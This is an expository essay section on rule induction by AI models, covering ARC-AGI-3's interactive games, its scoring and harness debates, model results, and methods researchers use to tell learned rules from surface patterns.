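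## ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Players have to work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning by acting and watching what happens. In Eleusis, by contrast, players know from the start that they are looking for a rule about the next card.

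ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine things the player learned earlier. The designers used no letters, numbers or recognizable objects such as keys, and they tried to avoid resemblances to existing games.

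In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket and another applies paint with it. The top-left corner shows a small picture. The player has to discover that the bucket's direction determines where the paint goes, and that the aim is to reproduce the picture. Eight of the 11 people who tried this game finished it, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

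### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. No participant saw the same game twice. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

This is the basis for ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. All 10 people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

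The benchmark also measures how quickly a player learns, by counting moves. The human baseline for a level was originally the number of moves made by the second-best player. ARC Prize found that this rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early choice could put the lowest count out of reach. By April it had switched to the median player among those who completed the level. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than the median of everyone who tried.

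If the baseline for a level is h moves and the machine takes a moves, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline is 10 moves:

| Machine's moves | h/a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 2, cut to 1.15 | 132% |

The cap stops a lucky result on one level from dominating the total score. (The report's text gives the maximum as 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which makes it 132%.) The first row illustrates the formula but wouldn't occur in an official test, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore 4%.

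Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. A model that finishes only the first three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%. A score of 25% could therefore come from a model that finished every level with twice the human number of moves, or from one that played well but got stuck early.

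Only moves in the game count toward the score. A model can reason at any length before each move, while people had about 20 minutes per game. ARC Prize also paid people for finishing games, not for using few moves. A machine that beats the human baseline has learned from less interaction with the game, but not necessarily with less thinking.

### From below 1% to 100%

The table shows 2026 results on the semi-private games. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and is allowed to do during a test. ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses in September.

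| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run with the adapter in which Astra scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

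For the last three models, ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the higher scores but doesn't name the harness. The Gemini and GPT-6.2 scores match the adapter results in Faisal's account of ARC Prize's December announcement, and Fable's 97.7% presumably comes from an adapter too. Only Faisal gives standard-harness scores for these three models. In his figures, the best model depends on the harness, with Fable leading under the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leading with the adapter.

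Success on ARC's static puzzles doesn't guarantee success on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The static puzzles come with examples, but an ARC-AGI-3 player has to produce and remember its own. The two harnesses differ in how they handle that memory.

### What the harnesses keep and discard

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol was largely due to lost memory. The standard harness kept a record of past moves and the model's visible replies but discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out its plans again each time.

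The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids. One level of the game vc33 takes people about 50 moves. By the end of a level that long, the history would no longer include the level's first grids.

OpenAI tested Sol on the public games with two changes. It kept Sol's private reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

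The provider's adapter that ARC Prize introduced in September makes the same two changes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than under the standard harness at maximum effort.

Memory doesn't explain all of the progress, though. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. Under the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's score without its memory intact was also well above the 38.3% Sol reached with its memory intact, although the two were tested on different sets of games.

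Under the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize gave every model the same plain harness, partly to make comparisons between companies fair and partly because a harness can contain its designer's knowledge of the games. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games. ARC Prize also holds that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

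The two sides have since moved closer together. The Decoder quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs.

The standard score measures both how well a model works out a game and how well it writes notes for later moves, since it keeps no other record of its thinking. The adapter score measures the model together with the memory its developer built for it. The adapter score seems more relevant to rule induction, because a model can find a rule and then lose it between moves. It is also closer to the human test, since people remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score is still useful for comparing models under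 equal conditions.

### How models misread the games

In May 2026 ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common errors.

The most frequent failure was to identify what a control did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never used the two keys together to copy the target picture, and it scored zero.

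Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted moves testing ideas from Breakout. This inductive bias was unlikely to help because the designers had tried to avoid familiar games.

The third error was winning a level with a wrong theory. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while working from the theory that a click teleported its character, because the level could be won despite the mistake. On the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, Opus switched to clicking on each target "to fill it" and never recovered. Unintended rules similarly produced correct grids in ConceptARC, but here the next level exposed the mistake.

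The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it, right or wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, it named the mirror effect that governs the game, then abandoned it for ideas based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

Some of these failures may have come from the harness. Opus discovered an important feature of ar25 on move 227 and then lost track of it, as one would expect if the harness had discarded its reasoning. ARC Prize's analysis came before OpenAI's experiment and didn't separate the harness's effects from the models' own errors. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is also less direct, because its official runs returned no reasoning and ARC Prize had to run it again in a special mode that asked for more explanation.

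### Writing the rules down

Stronger models wrote much more precise notes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. Astra went further and made up a compact shorthand as it played. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, its notes included entries like these:

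- **"9−=(39,4)"** records where to click to operate a control, apparently the one that shortens the colour-9 mechanism.
- **"Lengths: 14=1"** records the current length of the colour-14 mechanism.
- **"extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1"** is a plan, with the steps in order.

The first entry is a small rule about cause and effect, the second describes the situation, and the third uses such rules to reach a goal. The notation covers the step from knowing what a control does to using it to reach a goal, which Opus 4.7 missed in cd82.

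A model that can run code can also write the rules as a program. ARC Prize tested Astra this way with PRO-LONG, a harness that stores the full history externally and lets the model look up the parts it needs. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened in the game.

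Schema, a more specialized harness, is built around this method of writing the rules as a program and checking it against past observations. The method resembles the propose-and-check systems for list functions, but instead of working from a fixed set of examples, the player can make a move to find out which of two programs is right. It can also test a plan in the program without using moves in the game. Strands Agents, whose own harness uses PRO-LONG, reports that Schema and a similar system reach comparable scores but use 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens.

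Frieder's competition agent keeps its discoveries in files instead. It tests an idea about the game with a few moves, then records the idea as confirmed or rejected. A list of rejected ideas should help prevent the kind of drifting that GPT-5.5 showed in ar25. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% on the private games, and the grand prize remains unclaimed.

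### Did the models induce the rules?

A perfect score on the public games proves little, since ARC Prize itself released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is some evidence that GPT-5.6 could put what it had learned into words, but Gemini didn't have to work out for itself how the games worked.

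The semi-private games are much better evidence. A model can't replay a solution it has never seen, and ARC Prize rejected levels after the first if random play won them more than once in 10,000 tries. A false theory may work for one level, as in ka59, but it has to keep working as later levels introduce new layouts and combinations. Astra finished nearly every level, usually in fewer moves than people needed. It probably couldn't have done this without rules that predicted the effects of its moves.

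These may not be the rules the designers had in mind, since a narrower rule that holds on every level of a game would earn the same score. Each game is a program, so researchers could compare a model's stated rules with the real ones, but there appears to be no such published comparison for Astra. ARC Prize's examples of Astra's notes are selected highlights, and the model's private reasoning is hidden. As with the static puzzles, it is also unclear how much the leading models have been trained on similar material.

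Gary Marcus, who argued in 1999 that infants must have rules about variables, sees Astra's notes as vindication for symbolic models of the world. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also says that nobody knows how robust the ability is and doubts that it will carry over fully to open-ended tasks. The notes show that Astra writes and uses symbols, as a person does with pencil and paper, but they don't show that the network computes with symbols internally.

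ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they could finish the games. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have a narrow format, the same move always has the same effect in the same situation, and every game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

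Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will address the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones. It may test rule induction less than the earlier versions did, since a task that requires invention need not have a hidden rule for the solver to find.

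## How to tell a learned rule from a surface pattern

In each of the nine task families, a learner can get at least some answers right without finding the rule. The table compares the families and gives an example for each of what could be mistaken for finding the rule.

| Tasks | What the learner sees | Does it choose its tests? | What it must produce | What could imitate success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
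| Logical categories | Labelled objects | No, except in games like Bruner's | Labels for new objects, sometimes the rule | Resemblance to the labelled objects |
| Number concepts and list functions | Members of a hidden set, or pairs of lists | No | Judgments of other numbers, or a new list | Closeness to the numbers shown, or a patchwork of special cases |
| Sequences and invented words | Strings or instructions that follow a pattern | No | A judgment, a missing word or a row of circles | Familiar letter pairs, or words that always had the same role |
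| Letter-string analogies | One string and its changed version | No | Another string, changed in the same way | Familiarity with the ordinary alphabet |
| Raven's matrices and Bongard problems | An incomplete grid, or two sets of drawings | No | A choice of panel, or a stated rule | The most common features among the answer choices |
| ARC puzzles | A few pairs of grids | No | A complete new grid | Patterns in the numbers that stand for colours |
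| Blicket detector | Objects on a machine that is lit or dark | Sometimes | The blickets, sometimes the rule | How often an object was there when the machine lit up |
| 2-4-6 task | One triple that fits, then yes-or-no answers | Yes | The rule | A remembered answer to the published puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | A screen that changes after each move | Yes | Moves that win | Replayed moves, or a false theory that happens to win a level |

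### New materials

Researchers usually check whether a model has learned a rule by changing the materials. Llama3-70B completed ABA patterns made of randomly chosen words, so it can't have relied on associations between those words. But new materials rule out only the patterns that the change disrupts. Barrett's network scored about as well on new matrices as on ones like its training items, yet it scored no better than guessing when a colour rule applied to shapes for the first time.

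Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that no finite number of successes can prove that a learner has a particular rule. They borrow an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose you have only added numbers below 57, and now have to add 68 and 57. You would say 125. But your past sums also fit a function Kripke calls "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Your past answers therefore can't show which of the two functions you were using. Testing you on numbers up to 1,000 would rule out this version of quus, but not one that starts to differ from addition at 1,001.

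The argument applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that only people have rules. Experimenters can still exclude the more plausible alternatives to a learned rule. A network that seems to have learned addition, for example, may have learned a procedure that works only for numbers no longer than those in its training. Barman and colleagues tested this with longer numbers. All their models were nearly perfect up to the training length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. A learner that has the rule but loses track of digits should get worse gradually, so the researchers take the sudden collapse as a sign that the models lacked the rule. The collapse could also have happened because the models had trouble keeping track of positions they never met in training. The researchers tried six remedies from the literature, and many extended the range of lengths the models could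 handle without removing the collapse.

### Setting the rule against resemblance

Items on which the rule and resemblance disagree are harder to pass by accident. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a general test of this kind by controlling which combinations of features appear in training. In their example, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. A learner gets one of three training sets and then has to name a green circle, which is in none of them:

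| Training set | Dax | Fep | Rule learner's answer | Resemblance learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond | purple diamond | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond | purple diamond, purple circle | dax | undecided |

In the cue-conflict set, colour and shape separate the examples equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. People tend to go by shape and would probably say "fep".

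The zero-shot set is so named because none of its examples are circles, not because it lacks examples. Both kinds of learner should label the green circle "dax", because it shares only its colour with any example.

The partial-exposure set adds a purple circle, which is a fep. Feps now come in both shapes, so a learner looking for the simplest rule concludes that shape doesn't determine the label and still classifies the green circle as a dax. A learner that goes by resemblance has a tie, because the green circle has the same colour as the green diamond, a dax, and the same shape as the purple circle, a fep.

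Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on resemblance, which they call exemplar bias, as accuracy after zero-shot training minus accuracy after partial exposure. The difference is 0 for a perfect rule learner, which scores 1.0 both times, and 0.5 for a pure resemblance learner, which scores 1.0 after zero-shot training and 0.5 after partial exposure. They measure the preference between features separately, as accuracy after cue-conflict training minus 0.5.

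The first test of the measure used points in a plane. A model that could only draw a straight line between the categories showed no exemplar bias, a model that classified points by their nearness to training examples showed a lot, and neural networks fell in between.

Next, a recurrent network learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film", and all the test reviews contained it. After training on reviews without the word, the network got 84% of the test reviews right. In the partial exposure condition, the training set also included reviews with the word, but only ones with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews. Accuracy fell to 30.1%, which gives an exemplar bias of 0.54.

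That is well below the 50% a tie would produce. Part of the drop reflects how much more easily the network learned the word than the sentiment (its accuracy after cue-conflict training was 19.7%). To isolate the effect of resemblance, Dasgupta and colleagues tested six pairs of features in photographs of faces. They estimated that accuracy would fall after partial exposure even if both features were equally easy to learn.

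In the face experiments, one network had to recognize men and was tested on photographs of blond men. It got 75.1% right when trained without photographs of blond women, but 60.2% when they were included. Those photographs were consistent with what the network had to learn, so they shouldn't have harmed a learner that had the rule.

The networks may have merely picked up a correlation, such as the one between "film" and sentiment. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that other training sets with the same correlation caused little or no drop. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, with equal numbers in each category, any other set with that correlation must include some examples of the combination being tested.

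Like other tests of this kind, the design can't distinguish using a rule from judging resemblance on a single feature. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree, and consider a learner more rule-based the fewer features it uses.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found that whether a transformer follows the rule depends on where it gets the examples. A transformer always followed the rule when the examples were part of its training, but when they were in its input, one trained on artificial data picked the two tied labels equally often, as resemblance predicts. It followed the rule from examples in its input only after training on sequences that required this. With the examples in the input, a language model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based, and one with 1 billion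 was hardly rule-based. Most of the machine tests in the table put the examples in the input, so evidence about what networks learn in training doesn't directly apply to them.

Matching by resemblance and applying a rule often give the same answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that turned the invented word "friquish" into "friquishness", and attributes this to resemblance to words like "selfish". But a rule that adjectives ending in "-ish" take "-ness" would give the same result. The review also suggests that the circuits inside language models match by similarity rather than apply rules, which is hard to reconcile with the mechanism for ABA patterns in Llama3-70B.

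### Asking for the rule

Asking the model what rule it is using may seem simpler. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, did this with strings of five words, labelled by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They first checked that a model followed the rule, including on strings altered to contain a near miss, such as "parisian" in place of "paris", and then asked it to state the rule.

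The table covers the three rules that each model followed best:

| Model | Labels right on altered strings | Picked the right rule from two | Stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 100% | 72% |

The two models labelled strings about equally well, but GPT-3 could neither state the rules nor pick the right one from two choices. Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further until it followed ten of the rules more than 90% of the time, but it stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts. Training it on correct explanations of other rules barely helped, and the model still never correctly stated seven of the ten.

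GPT-3 evidently could label strings without being able to explain how. A correct explanation doesn't prove that a model used the rule it states, either. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model might produce the most likely description of the examples without using the process that produced its labels. GPT-4's "wudsy" rules present the same difficulty, because they agreed with its labels but GPT-4 had written them down before labeling.

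Wrong statements are also hard to interpret if the examples fit several rules. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) avoided this problem by giving models 100 or 200 labelled examples that fit only one concept. Four open models often labelled new cases accurately but did poorly at stating the whole concept. They tended to include attributes that didn't matter and to allow too many values for those that did. Telling them both the relevant attributes and the allowed values helped a great deal, but adding one unnecessary value could undo much of the benefit. Written reasoning didn't reliably help. Training the models to state concepts as well as label cases helped, and their labels stayed as accurate as before.

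A model may have even less access to a rule it acquired in training. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026), a small Llama model learned to avoid five ingredients in recipes without being told about the ban. The share of dishes for which it left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked which of a chef's usual ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.48 of the five ingredients before training and at most 0.16 afterwards.

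Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the constraints and only failed to list them, because its answers about which ingredients it would use matched its recipes 87.8% of the time. But the recipes left out garlic, one of the five ingredients the model was supposed to avoid, only 19% of the time, so the 87.8% match can hardly show that it had learned to leave out all five.

Other models did better in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025), which reports that they could accurately state how much weight they had learned to give different attributes in a decision, and that training made them more accurate. Rating given factors may be easier for models than listing forbidden ones from memory. Still, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites evidence that models' explanations sometimes systematically leave out the factors behind their decisions.

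A model can also lose part of a rule when it puts the rule into words. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) tested models on translation puzzles, in which they had to infer a language's rules from a few pairs of sentences. Models that wrote down a rule and kept refining it often did worse than models that answered directly. The paper suggests that each restatement dropped subtle details. A vague or faulty statement is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rule, as it was for the people who learned Reber's grammars.

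### Acting on the rule

*HERO'S JOURNEY*, a set of text games by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), compares the rule a model states with how it plays. In one game, the player must defeat a guardian with the right weapon. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size, and its role determines the colour. For example, a ranger needs a colossal weapon and a berserker a grey one. The player reads accounts of earlier fights, which are enough to work out the rule, and then meets a new combination, such as a ranger who is also a berserker. In four of the eight games, the hidden rule instead determines which extra steps are needed and when, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

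The score rewards players who don't have to try everything. If it would take n attempts to try every possibility, a player who succeeds on attempt t gets

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With n = 9, a success on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25, and on the ninth 0. Zheng and colleagues multiply the average of these scores by the share of games won. Separately, the model describes the rule, and another language model grades that description from 0 to 2.

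Better descriptions of the rule correlated with more efficient play, at 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. The data cover six models and eight games, but only seven people. Among the models, the correlation was stronger for weapons (0.72) than for procedures (0.36). Some models, particularly Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly well despite describing the rule very badly, and they played better than people whose descriptions were equally bad.

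A correlation like this could arise because stronger models are better at both things. Zheng and colleagues therefore varied the number of useful accounts that two of the models could read. In most games, scores rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule. In several of these games, doubling the number of accounts beyond that point made no difference. This is what we would expect from a player that works out the rule.

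In one of the weapon games, scores peaked when the accounts were incomplete, then fell as the accounts became fuller. Copying a weapon at random from the accounts would explain this. If the accounts mention three weapons and one is right, a random pick succeeds a third of the time. If fuller accounts mention six, the chance falls to a sixth. The models' scores followed the chance of copying the right weapon more closely than they followed the evidence for the rule.

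### Errors, tests and mechanisms

A learner that finds the same problems hard as people do is not necessarily solving them the same way, because a complicated rule with little evidence is hard for any learner. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) used problems from a linguistics olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language. The parts that were hard for contestants also tended to be hard for models, with a correlation of 0.57. GPT-3 found the same kinds of letter-string problem hard as students did, but it still did badly when the alphabet changed. Contradictions in a model's answers are more informative. The olympiad's jurors noticed that models sometimes gave incompatible analyses of the same phenomenon within a single problem, which a solver with one rule for it would not do.

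Human-like errors are better evidence of whether a model learns the way people do than of whether it has learned the rule. After training on the correct "wudsy" labels, Gemma became more accurate but matched people less closely.

The tests a learner chooses can show which alternatives it considered. DeepSeek R1, for example, named one object as the only blicket without ever testing it alone. But a learner can choose good tests and still draw a bad conclusion, as GPT-5.2-Chat did in the "artifact" game.

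The most direct evidence that a model has learned a rule comes from changing its internal activity and observing how its answers change. Yang and colleagues shifted Llama's answers by swapping in the activity that represented a word's role. High accuracy alone doesn't always show that a model has learned a rule, since some of Li and Webb's networks scored near the maximum on ordinary problems but hardly used abstract roles.

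A model can also have a working mechanism for applying a rule and still score poorly. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* found a similar three-stage mechanism in models that had not yet seen enough examples to answer accurately. When a model had seen only one example, copying in activity from runs with more examples raised its accuracy from 17% to 88%. This shows that the model could apply the rule, but it may not have worked out the rule from one example, since the copied activity may have carried information about it. Such experiments have so far mostly covered very simple rules, and they require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers seldom have for the leading commercial models.

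### Contamination, prompts and unequal conditions

A model might answer Wason's puzzle from memory. New items prevent this, but the model may still have learned the test's format in training, as Gemini 3 Deep Think had learned ARC's colours.

It is hard to disguise published test items well enough to stop a model from recalling them. Some researchers put sentences from real languages into cipher before asking a model to work out the grammar. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) points out that if the cipher stays within the language's own alphabet, the accented letters still reveal the language. When the researchers did block recall, the models used another shortcut and chose whatever is most common among the world's languages. Unpublished items, such as ARC Prize's semi-private games, are safer.

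Scores also change with the wording of the prompt, which may be why Ellis's results from GPT-4 were so different from those of Loo and colleagues. To reduce this problem, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave each task in 30 versions, combining three phrasings of the instructions with ten layouts.

When an irrelevant change lowers a model's score, the model may never have learned the rule, or the change may have made the examples harder to read. Either could have caused the drop when Beger and colleagues replaced ARC's digits with symbols. A change that has little effect is easier to interpret. Zheng and colleagues found that replacing meaningful names with invented ones made little difference in their games, so what the models knew about the names can't explain much of their success.

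Comparing models with people is also difficult because they seldom take the same test. De Langis and colleagues tried to test both under the same conditions on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and learns after each card only whether the choice was right. The rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Adults usually find the new rule within about two cards and get 70% to 80% right. Six open models got 27% to 44% right and didn't improve as they saw more cards under the same rule.

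People have about a second to answer in this test, so de Langis and colleagues left out reasoning models and didn't ask the other models to reason in writing. That seems fair, though nobody knows how much written reasoning corresponds to a second of human thought. The models also had to keep track of a long text conversation, and their accuracy declined as it went on. The choice of harness for ARC-AGI-3 raises the same problem of fairness.

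The right test conditions depend on what the experimenter wants to know. To find out whether a model can learn a rule at all, it makes sense to test it under the conditions in which it does best, as psychologists did with infants when they stopped using tests that relied on hand control. To show that a model beats people, or learns as they do, the experimenter has to test both under conditions that are as similar as possible.

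### When an unintended rule is right

In several of the results above, a rule counts as a failure because it isn't the one the designer intended. Critics can object that this scoring measures only similarity to people, which is the bias Millière and Rathkopf warn against.

Beger and colleagues agree that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But they were testing a claim about humanlike abstraction, so the relevant test is whether a system abstracts as people do. They also argue that a system will be better able to explain itself to people and work with them if it shares their abstractions.

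Kripke's answer to his puzzle offers designers another defence. He held that 125 is the right answer because a community of speakers would correct anyone who said 5. The designer's rule could then stand for how people in general would continue the examples. But this makes agreement with people part of what "correct" means, which is what the critics object to. Barman and colleagues also note that a benchmark is only a fixed record of such judgments, so it contains no response to an answer nobody foresaw.

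Many cases can be judged without settling this question. Gemini's tie-breaking rule for one ConceptARC puzzle could give a different answer if someone renumbered the colours, which any judge would consider a defect.

Other unintended rules, such as "change the first letter to *e*", have no such defect. That rule led some people to answer *eirkl* in a letter-string problem. Marking the answer wrong only shows that the solver and the designer preferred different rules. Sherburn and colleagues avoided this by accepting an unexpected rule if it described the model's own answers across a wide range of inputs.
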